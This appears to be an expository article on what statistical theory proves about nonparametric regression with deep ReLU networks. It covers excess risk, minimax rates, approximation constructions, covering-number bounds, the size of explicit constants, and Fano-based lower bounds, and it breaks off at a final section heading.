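# What statistical theory proves about regression with deep neural networks, and what it leaves unexplained about overparameterised ones

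## The regression problem and the terms in which error is measured

Regression is the problem of predicting a number from a set of measurements, such as the price of a house from its size and location. In nonparametric regression, the statistician assumes that the relation has some general property, usually smoothness, rather than a formula with a few unknown coefficients, such as a straight line. Deep neural networks can fit such a relation, as can older methods such as kernel smoothing, splines and wavelets. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule fitted to a sample predicts new cases, and its theorems describe how accurate these methods can be with a given amount of data.

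### The model and the excess risk

The data are n independent pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ), all from the same distribution, and the standard model for them is

Y = f0(X) + ξ.

X is a list of d numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Y is the response. The noise ξ has mean zero and variance σ² and does not depend on X. The task is to recover the unknown regression function f0 from the sample, where f0(x) is the average response at the input x.

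A feedforward neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The last layer omits the nonlinear function and returns a single number. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, the nonlinear function is max(x, 0), so the network is a piecewise linear function of its input. The depth is the number of layers, the width is the size of the largest hidden layer, and the trainable parameters are the weights and biases.

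The usual measure of how badly a function f predicts is its risk under squared loss, R(f) = E(Y − f(X))², where the average runs over fresh pairs. Putting f0(X) + ξ in place of Y and expanding the square gives

R(f) = E(f(X) − f0(X))² + σ².

The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero and is independent of X. No function can have a risk below σ², and f0 attains it. The excess risk R(f) − R(f0) is therefore the expected squared distance between f and f0 on a fresh input. This distance is averaged over the input distribution, so the excess risk can be small even when f is far from f0 in regions where inputs seldom fall. On real data, nobody knows f0 or σ², so an experimenter can measure the test error, which estimates the excess risk plus σ², but cannot measure the excess risk by itself.

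### Three sources of error

Training searches a class F of networks, typically everything that one architecture can compute under some limit on its weights, for a network with a small empirical risk Rₙ(f), the average squared error on the n training examples. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a long review of the field, trace the excess risk of the resulting network f̂ to three sources:

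- Approximation error is the excess risk of the best network in F. It would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training.
- Statistical error comes from seeing n examples instead of the whole distribution. The simplest measure of it is the largest gap between R(f) and Rₙ(f) over all networks f in F.
- Optimisation error is the amount by which the empirical risk of f̂ exceeds the lowest empirical risk in F.

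One inequality joins them:

excess risk of f̂ ≤ approximation error + 2 × (largest gap between R and Rₙ) + optimisation error.

This follows from comparing f̂ with any other network g in F. R(f̂) exceeds Rₙ(f̂) by at most the largest gap between R and Rₙ over F, Rₙ(f̂) exceeds Rₙ(g) by at most the optimisation error, and Rₙ(g) exceeds R(g) by at most the largest gap again. The excess risk of f̂ is therefore at most the excess risk of g plus the optimisation error and twice the largest gap. The excess risk of the best g is the approximation error. A bigger class lowers the approximation error and, on this measure, raises the statistical error, so much of the theory consists of choosing a network size that balances the two.

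Most of the theorems set the optimisation error to zero by assuming that the estimator is an empirical risk minimiser, a network in F with the smallest possible empirical risk. *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) keeps the optimisation error as a separate quantity and proves that, for the sparse networks it studies, an estimator is close to optimal if and only if it almost minimises the empirical risk. The paper leaves open whether stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method of many small downhill steps, gets that close to the minimum.

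Two target functions with the same guaranteed rate can differ greatly in how hard they are for a trained network to learn. In their discussion of Schmidt-Hieber's paper, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers to learn two targets from 75,000 to 250,000 examples. Each target was a one-variable curve applied to a single weighted sum of 500 inputs, and Schmidt-Hieber's theorem gives both the same very fast rate, about (log n)²/n. The networks learned one target from little data but had difficulty with the other at every depth. This does not contradict the theorem, which leaves its constants unspecified.

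### Smoothness and the minimax rate

How fast the excess risk can fall as n grows depends on how f0 is restricted. Without some restriction there is no useful rate, because no method can recover a function that jumps about arbitrarily between the sampled points. The classical restriction is Hölder smoothness, with an index β > 0 that is roughly the number of bounded derivatives of f0 and need not be a whole number.

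For the exact definition, write β = k + r, where k is the largest integer strictly below β and r lies above 0 and at most at 1. A function belongs to the Hölder class with constant B if its partial derivatives up to order k exist and never exceed B in size, and if every partial derivative ∂f of order exactly k satisfies

|∂f(x) − ∂f(y)| ≤ B ‖x − y‖^r for all x and y.

When β = 1/2, the function can change between two points by at most B times the square root of the distance between them, which permits very jagged graphs. When β = 1, it can change by at most B times the distance (the Lipschitz condition). When β = 2, the same Lipschitz limit applies to the function's slopes, so the graph has no corners.

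The benchmark for all methods is the minimax risk,

inf over methods f̂ of ( sup over f0 in the class of E(f̂(X) − f0(X))² ).

A method's worst-case error is its largest error over all f0 in the class, and the minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. The minimax rate is the speed at which the minimax error falls as n grows. Jiao and colleagues use the term only when there is a lower bound that holds for every method and an upper bound of the same order that some method attains. Both bounds must concern the same class of functions, the same measure of error and the same kind of data.

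For Hölder classes the rate has been known for more than forty years. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found it for the unsquared distance, and squaring gives

n^(-2β/(2β+d)).

The proof of the lower bound constructs many functions in the class that no method can tell apart using n noisy observations. For the upper bound, Schmidt-Hieber shows that sparse deep ReLU networks attain the rate for every β, up to logarithmic factors, whereas methods based on piecewise linear approximation typically stop benefiting from smoothness beyond β = 2. *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) removes those factors for ordinary fully connected networks, for every β and every d, and its proof needs only an approximate empirical risk minimiser. So if smoothness is all that one knows about f0, a well-chosen deep network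 attains the best possible rate.

The trouble is the d in the exponent. With β = 2 the rate is n^(-4/(4+d)), and halving the error takes 2^((4+d)/4) times as much data:

| Input variables d | Rate for β = 2 | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | n^(-1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 20 | n^(-1/6) | 64 times as much |
| 100 | n^(-1/26) | 2^26, about 67 million, times as much |

This is the curse of dimensionality. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input variables, which makes the factor 2^769, a number with 232 digits. Extra smoothness can in principle offset extra dimensions, but at d = 100, β would have to be 50 to recover the n^(-1/2) rate of the first row. Schmidt-Hieber calls the rates at such dimensions "extremely slow" and judges the huge samples of modern applications far too small to make up for them. Networks still predict well on images, which smoothness alone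 cannot explain, and the search for faster rates has concentrated on additional structure in f0 or in where the inputs lie.

### Rates and bounds at a stated sample size

A rate leaves out the constants. A typical result states that excess risk ≤ C × n^(-2β/(2β+d)) whenever n ≥ n₀, where both C and n₀ may depend on d, sometimes strongly. Ghorbani and colleagues give an example from Schmidt-Hieber's theory, the additive model, in which f0 is a sum of d functions of one variable each. The proof works only once n reaches the order of d^d, which is already ten billion examples for ten variables, even though the exponent in the rate does not depend on d. The fault here lies in the proof, since writing the sum differently repairs it and other methods learn additive models with less data.

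A nonasymptotic bound holds at a stated finite n and shows how its constants depend on the dimension. Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds*, prove one for ReLU networks whose width and depth grow with two whole numbers, N and M. The bound is the sum of a statistical term and an approximation term, and the approximation term is fully explicit:

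324 × B² × (k+1)⁴ × d^(2k + max(β, 1)) × (NM)^(-4β/d).

For a fixed β, the factor in front grows like a power of d. This improves on many earlier results, in which it grew exponentially, like 2^d or worse. The paper gives the example of a genomic dataset with 20,531 variables and 801 samples, for which an exponential factor would make the bound useless.

Even the improved constants are large. In an easy case, with β = 2, d = 4 and B = 1, the approximation term is 1,327,104/(NM)². Since f0 never exceeds 1 in size, a network that always outputs zero has an excess risk of at most 1, so the bound is of no use until NM passes 1,152. With N = M = 34, just above that threshold, the theorem's formulas give a network 744,192 units wide and 25,704 layers deep. The bound also includes a statistical term, which contains a constant whose value the theorem does not specify. Theorists call a bound vacuous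 when it is true but too large to be informative. A much smaller network may well have a tiny error, but this bound does not establish that.

### Overparameterisation and interpolation

A network is overparameterised if it has more trainable parameters than there are training examples. Such networks have been normal in image recognition for years. Schmidt-Hieber cites AlexNet, an early deep network with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images. A network interpolates if it fits every training example exactly, including the noise, so that f̂(Xᵢ) = Yᵢ for all i. Overparameterisation makes interpolation easy, and people often conflate the two. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) construct a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters that can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions.

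Neither overparameterisation nor interpolation implies the other. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem covers networks that are overparameterised but do not interpolate. It allows far more potential parameters than examples, but it forces most of them to be zero, and the few that remain cannot fit the noise. This does not describe practice very well, since Ghorbani and colleagues found no sparsity in the trained weights of VGG-19, an image network with about 143 million parameters. A network can also interpolate without being overparameterised. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves that a deep ReLU network can memorise n reasonably separated points with about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For a million examples that means thousands of parameters, provided that each weight can have a great many digits.

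The number of parameters in a class of functions is an unreliable guide to its capacity, meaning its flexibility in fitting arbitrary data. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the textbook example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter, α, but infinite capacity by the standard measure.

The classical guarantees depend on capacity because they use uniform convergence, the property that training error and true error are close for all functions in the class at once. For classification, a class has this property exactly when its capacity is finite, and a smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee. If the class is rich enough to interpolate noisy data, the interpolating network has an empirical risk of zero and a true risk of at least σ². The largest gap between R and Rₙ is therefore at least σ², however much data one collects.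 The inequality that relates the three errors then cannot give a bound on the excess risk below 2σ², though the excess risk itself might still be close to zero.

Large networks seem to be in this situation. The architectures that Zhang and colleagues trained could fit random labels, yet predicted well after training on the true ones. This is the central puzzle about overparameterised networks. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the classical theorems remain true but their conditions fail here, so there is no contradiction. Those theorems guarantee success under every possible distribution of the data. A class too rich for such a guarantee may still do well on the distributions that occur in practice, but its good performance then needs another explanation.

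### Kinds of evidence

Theorems about an ideal empirical risk minimiser can establish how much accuracy the data permit and, together with a lower bound, that no method does better over the same class, but they cannot establish that training reaches that accuracy. *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning* (Suh and Cheng, 2024) notes that assuming a global minimum is a strong assumption, because a neural network's loss surface is so irregular. Interpolation adds to the problem, because many networks then have zero empirical risk but make different predictions on new inputs, and the training method determines which network is found.

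Theorems about trained networks describe what a specified algorithm produces from its starting weights, so in principle they can cover the network a practitioner would obtain. However, they require extra assumptions. In the kernel regime, a very wide network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. This makes the mathematics tractable, but Suh and Cheng object that it leaves out feature learning, the network's ability to form its own useful representation of the input. The main alternative, mean-field theory, treats the weights as a continuous distribution and allows features to change, but it needs infinite width and is hard to extend to deep networks.

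Controlled experiments change one thing, such as the labels, and hold the architecture and training procedure fixed. A single clear result can refute a proposed explanation if the explanation implied that the change would matter and the change made no difference. An experiment alone cannot establish a convergence rate or a guarantee for untested networks and data.

Measured learning curves, which show how test error falls as the training set grows, come closest to a direct check on a predicted exponent. But the measured error includes the unknown σ², which has to be estimated before the slope can be calculated, and every curve covers a limited range of n. Two theories with quite different assumptions can also predict the same slope, and the curve then can't help choose between them.

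## How an upper bound on a network's error is proved

The proof that deep ReLU networks attain the rate n^(-2β/(2β+d)) has three steps. The first is to construct a network close to f0 by hand, which bounds the approximation error. The second is to bound the statistical error of the whole class that contains this network. The third is to choose the network size that minimises the sum of the two bounds. The estimator is defined as an empirical risk minimiser, so gradient descent plays no part in the proof. The hand-built network only has to exist, because the proof uses it only for comparison with the minimiser.

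### A network that squares a number

A ReLU network computes only piecewise linear functions, so it cannot compute even x² exactly. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed how to come very close with few units. The construction starts from a "tooth" function on the interval from 0 to 1:

t(x) = 2x for x < 1/2, and t(x) = 2(1 − x) for x ≥ 1/2.

Three ReLU units compute the function t exactly, since t(x) = 2 max(x, 0) − 4 max(x − 1/2, 0) + 2 max(x − 1, 0). Applying t to its own output gives a function with two teeth, and each further application doubles the number of teeth. After s applications, the result, t_s, is a sawtooth with 2^(s−1) teeth.

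These sawtooths turn out to be exactly the corrections needed to refine a piecewise linear approximation of x². Let f_m be the function that agrees with x² at the 2^m + 1 equally spaced points 0, 1/2^m, 2/2^m, …, 1 and is straight in between. Going from f_(m−1) to f_m adds a point in the middle of each interval. The old straight line lies above the curve by the same amount at every one of these midpoints, because x² has the same curvature everywhere. The correction is therefore a row of identical teeth, f_(m−1) − f_m = t_m/4^m. Since f_0(x) = x, adding up the corrections gives

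f_m(x) = x − t_1(x)/4 − t_2(x)/16 − … − t_m(x)/4^m.

If two points on the curve x² are a horizontal distance h apart, the straight line between them rises at most h²/4 above the curve. Here h = 2^(−m), so the maximum error of f_m is 2^(−2m−2).

Each extra layer divides the error by four, so nine compositions bring it to 2^(−20), just under one millionth. In their 2026 review, Jiao and colleagues arrange the calculation with at most five units per layer, so nine layers need at most 45 units. The function f_9 has 512 straight pieces. A network with a single hidden layer gains at most one breakpoint per unit, so it would need at least 511 units to compute f_9. Yarotsky proves that a ReLU network of fixed depth needs a number of units that grows like a power of 1/ε to come within ε of any twice-differentiable function that is not a straight line, whereas the deep network for x² needs only a multiple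 of log(1/ε).

### From squares to smooth functions

Squares give products, through the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

Three copies of the squaring network therefore multiply two numbers, again at a cost proportional to log(1/ε), and repeated multiplication gives any polynomial.

A smooth function is close to a polynomial on a small region, so the proof cuts the unit cube into K^d cells of side 1/K and replaces f0 near each grid point by its Taylor polynomial of degree k, where k is the largest integer strictly below β. The error is at most a constant times K^(−β). To join the local polynomials, the proof gives each grid point a piecewise linear bump function that is zero except near that point, with the bumps adding up to 1 everywhere. The approximation multiplies each polynomial by its bump and sums the products over all grid points. Yarotsky's multiplication network returns exactly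 zero when either factor is zero, so distant grid points contribute no error.

Counting the parameters is now easy. An error of ε requires K^(−β) ≈ ε, which means about ε^(−d/β) cells, and each cell costs a multiple of log(1/ε). Yarotsky's theorem says that, for whole-number β, one architecture with about

ε^(−d/β) × log(1/ε)

parameters can come within ε of every function in the class, at every point of the cube. With β = 2 and ε = 0.01, the first factor is 10,000 for four input variables and 10^20 for twenty. This is how the curse of dimensionality enters the proof: the number of cells explodes.

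Whether another construction could use fewer parameters depends on how the weights may vary with the target f0. Yarotsky shows that about ε^(−d/β) parameters are necessary if the weights must change continuously with f0. If the weights may jump, the lower bound drops to about ε^(−d/(2β)), but only for networks whose depth grows faster than any power of log(1/ε). Very deep networks reach this lower bound. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov--Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) cites a later proof by Yarotsky that networks with P parameters and depth proportional to P approximate Lipschitz functions with an error of order P^(−2/d). Constructions whose weights vary continuously with the target achieve only P^(−1/d). The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether any training method would find weights that depend so erratically on the target.

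### Counting width and depth separately

Later theorems keep track of width and depth instead of the total number of parameters. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions*, proved that a ReLU network with width of order N log N and depth of order M log M can approximate a function of whole-number smoothness β with an error proportional to

(NM)^(−2β/d).

Jiao and colleagues (2021) extended this to every β > 0. Their network has three parts. The first takes the input x and returns the number of the cell that contains it. The second takes the cell number and returns the Taylor coefficients for that cell, like a lookup table. The third evaluates the polynomial, using multiplication networks of the kind already described.

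The factor 2 in the exponent comes from the lookup table. A network with width of about N and depth of about M can store about N²M² table entries with only about N²M parameters, by packing many entries into the binary digits of a few weights. The grid can therefore have K^d = (NM)² cells, each of side (NM)^(−2/d), and the error is this side length raised to the power β, or (NM)^(−2β/d). If the depth is fixed, there are about as many parameters as entries, and the error is P^(−β/d), as in Yarotsky's first construction. If the width is fixed instead, the number of parameters P grows only in proportion to M, so the error falls to P^(−2β/d).

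A ReLU network is a continuous function, so the cell number it computes cannot jump from one integer to the next. The number must instead change gradually across a thin strip at each cell boundary, where the network's output may be badly wrong. The theorem excludes these strips. They can be made arbitrarily thin, so they do not affect the excess risk as long as X has a probability density. The same paper uses a network 3^d times as wide to achieve accuracy at every point.

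For β = 2 and d = 10, the factor in front of (NM)^(−2β/d) is about 320 million in Lu and colleagues' paper and 7,200 in Jiao and colleagues' later one. For d = 100, the factors are about 3 × 10^51 and 720,000. Jiao and colleagues obtained most of this improvement by showing that a function of d variables has at most (k+1)d^k partial derivatives of order up to k, whereas the earlier count grew exponentially with d.

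### Bounding the gap for all networks at once

The approximation error does not include the error that comes from training on a finite sample. For one network f, fixed in advance, the empirical risk Rₙ(f) is an average of n independent terms and typically differs from the true risk R(f) by order 1/√n. But the trained network f̂ depends on the data, and training tends to select networks whose empirical risk happens to be too low. The proof therefore has to bound the largest gap between Rₙ(f) and R(f) over the whole class F.

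The standard tool is symmetrisation, which gets rid of the unknown R(f). Imagine a second "ghost" sample of n examples from the same distribution. On average, the empirical risk of f on the ghost sample equals R(f). The expected largest gap between R and Rₙ is therefore at most the expected largest difference between the empirical risks on the two samples. Now pair each real example with a ghost example. Both come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing on average, and one may toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap. A swap reverses the sign of that pair's contribution. Splitting the two samples apart again gives

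E[largest R(f) − Rₙ(f)] ≤ 2 × E[max over f in F of (1/n) Σ sᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))²],

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expectation on the right is the Rademacher complexity of the losses. It measures how well the class can make its losses line up with pure coin tosses, which a rigid class does poorly and a very flexible one does well.

For a finite list of m functions whose absolute values never exceed b, Massart's lemma bounds this complexity by b√(2 log m / n). Because of the logarithm, the bound grows slowly with m. With a million functions and 10,000 examples, it is only 0.053b. A class F of networks is infinite, so the proof replaces it with a finite list chosen so that every network in F lies within ε of some member at all the sample points. The length of the shortest such list is the covering number at distance ε. The proof applies Massart's lemma to this list and adds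 a small term proportional to ε to account for the approximation.

It remains to bound the length of the list, and this is where the pseudo-dimension comes in. Take m inputs and a threshold for each. The pseudo-dimension of F is the largest m for which some choice of inputs and thresholds allows the class to produce all 2^m patterns of "above" and "not above". For straight lines a + cx it is 2. If the pseudo-dimension is v and the functions lie between −b and b, then a classical result in the 2026 review by Jiao and colleagues bounds the covering number on n ≥ v sample points by

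(4enb/(εv))^v, where e ≈ 2.718.

Its logarithm is roughly v × log n when ε is of order 1/n. The condition n ≥ v matters because the class may be able to produce every pattern on fewer than v points, in which case the data place no useful limit on the class.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, settled the size of v almost completely. The largest pseudo-dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters and L layers lies between

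c × PL log(P/L) and C × PL log P

for universal constants c and C. For the upper bound, fix the sample points and thresholds and let the weights vary. The space of weights splits into regions in which every unit is either on or off at each sample point. Within one region the output is a polynomial in the weights, and polynomials of limited degree can produce only a limited number of sign patterns. Beyond m of order PL log P, this number falls short of the required 2^m.

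For the lower bound, Bartlett and colleagues built a network that stores a table of labels in the binary digits of its weights. The first layer selects one weight, and the later layers read out its digits in blocks. Depth therefore adds capacity even with the same number of parameters. This happens only with activation functions that have slopes; for units whose output is a step function, capacity grows as P log P at any depth. Parameters near the input raise the upper bound more than those near the output, because more layers come after them.

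A fully connected network of width W has about W²L parameters and hence a pseudo-dimension of at most about W²L², up to a logarithm. Putting this into Massart's lemma bounds the expected largest gap by a multiple of

b² × WL/√n,

up to logarithmic factors, when b also bounds the responses. This is the slow bound.

### Why squared loss allows a faster bound

The slow bound is wasteful because it treats all networks as if their empirical risks were equally unreliable. With squared loss, networks close to f0 can be compared with f0 much more precisely. Define the excess loss of f on one example as

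D = (Y − f(X))² − (Y − f0(X))² = (f0(X) − f(X)) × (2Y − f(X) − f0(X)).

The mean of D is the excess risk, E(f(X) − f0(X))². Suppose that Y, f and f0 all lie between −b and b. The second factor is then at most 4b in size, so D² is at most 16b² (f(X) − f0(X))². Taking averages gives

variance of D ≤ E(D²) ≤ 16b² × excess risk of f.

So if a network has a small excess risk, its excess loss also has a small variance, because most of the noise is common to both squares and cancels in the difference. By contrast, the variance of the plain loss (Y − f(X))² generally stays positive even when f = f0.

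For a single network with excess risk r, the average of D over n examples has mean r and a standard deviation of at most 4b√(r/n). The network can match f0 on the sample by chance only if the fluctuation is about as large as r, and solving r = 4b√(r/n) gives r = 16b²/n. A network with much larger excess risk is unlikely to fit the sample as well as f0. For a whole class of networks, let H be the logarithm of the class's covering number. The fluctuation is then of order b√(rH/n), and the same calculation gives an r of order b²H/n, compared with b²√(H/n) in the slow bound.

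A rigorous proof has to cover networks at every level of r at once. The one in the 2026 review considers groups of networks defined by a limit on their excess risk and doubles the limit from one group to the next. To each group it applies Bousquet's inequality, a bound on the largest fluctuation that takes the variance into account, and it then adds up the probabilities of failure. The outcome is that, with high probability, every network f in the class satisfies

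excess risk of f ≤ 2 × (Rₙ(f) − Rₙ(f0)) + C × b²H/n,

apart from small remainder terms. Now let f be the empirical risk minimiser f̂. Its empirical risk is at most that of any other network g in the class, and the average of Rₙ(g) − Rₙ(f0) over samples is the excess risk of g. Choosing the best g gives

expected excess risk of f̂ ≤ 2 × approximation error + C × b² × W²L²/n,

up to logarithmic factors. The approximation error has acquired a factor of 2, which does not change the rate. In exchange, the statistical term has gone from WL/√n to its square.

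The assumption that Y is bounded rules out Gaussian noise. Jiao and colleagues (2021) assume only that very large responses are exponentially rare. They truncate the responses at a level that grows like log n and bound the effect of the truncation, which leaves several extra factors of log n in the error bound.

### Choosing the size of the network

Hold the depth fixed and let the width be about J. The approximation error, which is a squared distance, is then of order J^(−4β/d). With the slow bound, the total is

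J^(−4β/d) + J/√n.

The two terms are equal when J = n^(d/(2(4β+d))), and the excess risk is then of order n^(−2β/(4β+d)). With the fast bound, the total is

J^(−4β/d) + J²/n.

The terms are now equal when J = n^(d/(2(2β+d))), and the excess risk is then of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), the classical rate. At fixed depth the number of parameters is about J², or n^(d/(2β+d)).

| Smoothness and input variables | Slow bound | Fast bound | Parameters for the fast bound |
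|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, d = 4 | n^(-1/3) | n^(-1/2) | n^(1/2) |
| β = 1, d = 10 | n^(-1/7) | n^(-1/6) | n^(5/6) |
| β = 2, d = 100 | n^(-1/27) | n^(-1/26) | n^(25/26) |

The more careful statistical argument tightens the bound a lot in low dimensions but hardly at all in high ones, where the approximation error dominates.

The exponent d/(2β+d) is always below 1, so the best network in this analysis has fewer parameters than there are examples once n is large. With β = 1, d = 10 and a million examples, it has about 100,000 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. If a network with L layers has as many parameters as there are examples, then W²L = n and the statistical term W²L²/n equals L, which is at least 1. A bound of that size on the excess risk is vacuous for functions of ordinary scale. Such networks may still predict well, but a parameter count is too crude a measure of what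 they can do. Weight-norm bounds use the size of the weights instead.

Depth need not be fixed. The approximation term depends on the product NM and the statistical term on the product of width and depth, so one can exchange width for depth and keep the same rate. Jiao and colleagues calculate that a network of fixed width and growing depth needs only about the square root of the number of parameters that a wide, shallow one needs. Their results give both networks the same rate at the same n, so they do not support the further interpretation by Jiao and colleagues that the deep network needs only n examples where the wide one needs n². The saving in parameters relies on exact minimisation, and Jiao and colleagues warn that deeper networks can be harder to optimise.

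### The explicit bound, with numbers

The main theorem of the 2021 paper puts the pieces together. Take all ReLU networks of width 38(k+1)² d^(k+1) N⌈log₂(8N)⌉ and depth 21(k+1)² M⌈log₂(8M)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and cap their outputs at a level b of at least 1 and at least B, the Hölder constant of f0. If such a network has P parameters and L layers, the expected excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser is at most the sum of a statistical term and the approximation term given earlier,

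C b⁵ (log n)⁵ × PL log P / n + 324 B² (k+1)⁴ d^(2k+max(β,1)) × (NM)^(−4β/d),

provided that n is at least half the pseudo-dimension of the class. The half comes from symmetrisation, since the proof covers the class on 2n points, the real sample and the ghost sample together. The unspecified constant C does not depend on n, d or the network.

Take Lipschitz functions of ten variables, with β = 1, d = 10 and B = 1. Then k = 0 and the approximation term is

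3240 × (NM)^(−0.4).

At NM = 1,000,000 this equals 12.9, which is vacuous, since always predicting zero guarantees an excess risk of at most 1. It falls below 1 only when NM passes about 600 million, and it reaches 0.1 only at NM ≈ 1.9 × 10^11. In the narrowest version of the construction, with N = 1, that means 1,140 units per layer and about 160 trillion layers. The product PL in the statistical term is then about 3 × 10^34, and other combinations of width and depth make it larger. No dataset will ever have enough examples to bring that term down. (The constant should arguably be 648, because 324 is the square of 18 and the theorem's own decomposition doubles the approximation error. This would raise the required NM to about 1.1 × 10^12.)

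This number is so large mainly because of the constant 18 in the theorem's bound. A Lipschitz function with constant 1 varies by at most √10/K within a ten-dimensional cell of side 1/K, so ten cells per axis would be enough for an error of 0.316, whose square is 0.1. Since the construction has (NM)² = K^10 cells, this corresponds to NM = 10^5. The theorem's bound is 18√10/K, which requires 180 cells per axis. NM is then 180^5, or 1.9 × 10^11, which is larger by a factor of 18^5, nearly two million.

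For β > 1, the error is the sum of a Taylor term and a term for the network's imperfect arithmetic. The arithmetic term shrinks far faster as NM grows, but the proof bounds both terms by the more slowly shrinking expression to get a single formula. This produces a factor like 18(k+1)², nearly all of which is slack for large networks.

The bound on the statistical term also involves constants, and the proof uses an existing probability bound that contains the number 5,136. If the class contained only one network, overfitting would be impossible and the true value of the statistical term would be zero or negative. Even with responses cut off at 1, the proof's bound on that term would be about 18,700/n, which stays above 0.1 until n reaches 187,000.

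None of this slack affects the rate, because multiplying a bound by 324 leaves its exponent unchanged. Someone who only wants to prove a rate therefore has little reason to keep the constants small. But the slack does affect the sample size that the bound implies. With β = 1 and d = 10 the rate is n^(−1/6), so a bound that is 324 times too large overstates the number of examples needed to reach a given error by a factor of 324^6, or about 10^15.

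Likewise, a large upper bound is not evidence of a large error. The function f0(x) = x₁, which returns the first input variable, belongs to the class in this example. A single ReLU unit computes it exactly, so its approximation error is zero at every network size, including those where the bound is 12.9. Proving that the error must be large requires a lower bound.

### Removing the logarithms

Logarithmic factors can outweigh a power of n at realistic sample sizes. For networks of fixed width, the rate in the 2021 paper includes a factor of (log n)⁸. At n = 1,000,000, this factor is about 1.3 billion, while n^(−1/6) is 0.1.

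Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, attacked the problem through sharper covering numbers. They consider fully connected networks of width at most W and depth at most L, with no weight larger than A in size, where A ≥ 1. The upper bound on the covering number comes from rounding every weight to a fixed number of binary digits. Changing each weight by at most δ changes the output by at most L(W+1)^L A^(L−1) δ, which determines how many digits are enough, and the rounded networks then form the list. The base-2 logarithm of its length is at most

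30 × W²L × log₂((W+1)^L A^L / ε).

This is essentially the number of weights times the number of digits per weight, or the number of bits needed to write the network down. Upper bounds of this type already existed. Ou and Bölcskei add a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, valid when W and L are at least 60. They prove it by showing that such networks can produce a very large family of piecewise linear functions that all lie far apart. For this class, then, a better way of counting could improve the bound on the logarithm of the covering number by at most a constant factor.

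These covering numbers and a sharper approximation result together remove a factor of (log n)⁶ from the best earlier rate for Lipschitz functions, which makes the rate optimal. This factor matters even for very large samples. For a Lipschitz function of one variable, the optimal rate is n^(−2/3), but (log n)⁶ n^(−2/3) stays above 1 until n exceeds about 25 trillion.

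## What no method can beat, and where older methods fall short

An empirical risk minimiser over a suitable class of networks attains the rate n^(-2β/(2β+d)). Calling this rate optimal requires a proof that no method can do better. The proof uses an easier problem, in which f0 comes from a known list of functions and the method only has to identify which one it is. If n noisy examples are too few for that, no method can use them to estimate f0 accurately.

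### A grid of bumps

The argument below follows Schmidt-Hieber, except that it ends with Fano's inequality instead of a closely related theorem. Let the inputs be uniform on the unit cube and the noise Gaussian with variance σ².

We divide the cube into m^d cells of side 1/m and put a smooth bump in each cell that falls to zero at the cell's edges. Each bump is a copy of one fixed shape K, made m times narrower and scaled to a height of about m^(-β). Up to a constant, this is the greatest height the smoothness class allows, because making a function m times narrower multiplies its derivatives of order j by m^j.

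Switching each bump on or off gives 2^(m^d) functions, all in the class if K is small enough. The bumps do not overlap, so the squared distance between two of these functions is A m^(-2β-d) times the number of cells in which they differ, where A is the integral of K².

The proof needs patterns that differ in many cells, because mistaking one pattern for another that differs in a single cell adds very little error. Two random patterns differ in about half of the cells and very rarely in less than an eighth. The Varshamov–Gilbert bound from coding theory guarantees a list of at least 2^(m^d/8) patterns in which every pair differs in at least an eighth of the cells. With 800 cells, the list has at least 2^100 patterns, and every pair differs in at least 100 cells. The functions for any two patterns on the list are then at a squared distance of at least A m^(-2β)/8.

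The next step is to calculate how much the data reveal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the average strength of the evidence that a sample gives for its true source over a rival. For two regression functions f and g it equals n/(2σ²) times E(f(X) − g(X))². Functions on the list differ in at most all m^d cells, so their divergence is at most

D = nA m^(-2β)/(2σ²).

Fano's inequality says that if f0 is a random choice from M functions, and no pair has a divergence above D, then every method guesses wrongly with probability at least

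1 − (D + log 2)/log M.

Here log M is at least (m^d log 2)/8. A finer grid makes the list longer and the evidence weaker, and D is at most half of log M once

m^(2β+d) ≥ 8An/(σ² log 2).

Taking m of order n^(1/(2β+d)) is therefore enough. If there are also at least 32 cells, every method guesses wrong at least a quarter of the time.

Any estimator f̂ gives a guess at f0, namely the function on the list closest to f̂. When that guess is wrong, f̂ is at least half the minimum distance between listed functions away from f0, so the squared distance is at least A m^(-2β)/32. The excess risk averaged over the list is therefore at least A m^(-2β)/128, and the excess risk for some function on the list must be at least as large as this average. With the chosen m, this bound is a constant times n^(-2β/(2β+d)).

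With β = 2, d = 4, σ = 1 and a million examples, the grid has 1,000 cells with about 1,000 examples in each, ignoring constants. Averaging the responses in one cell leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.032. The bumps are also 0.032 high, so each is at the limit of what the data can detect. This height is chosen because taller bumps could be detected, and missing lower ones would add less error.

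### What the bound covers

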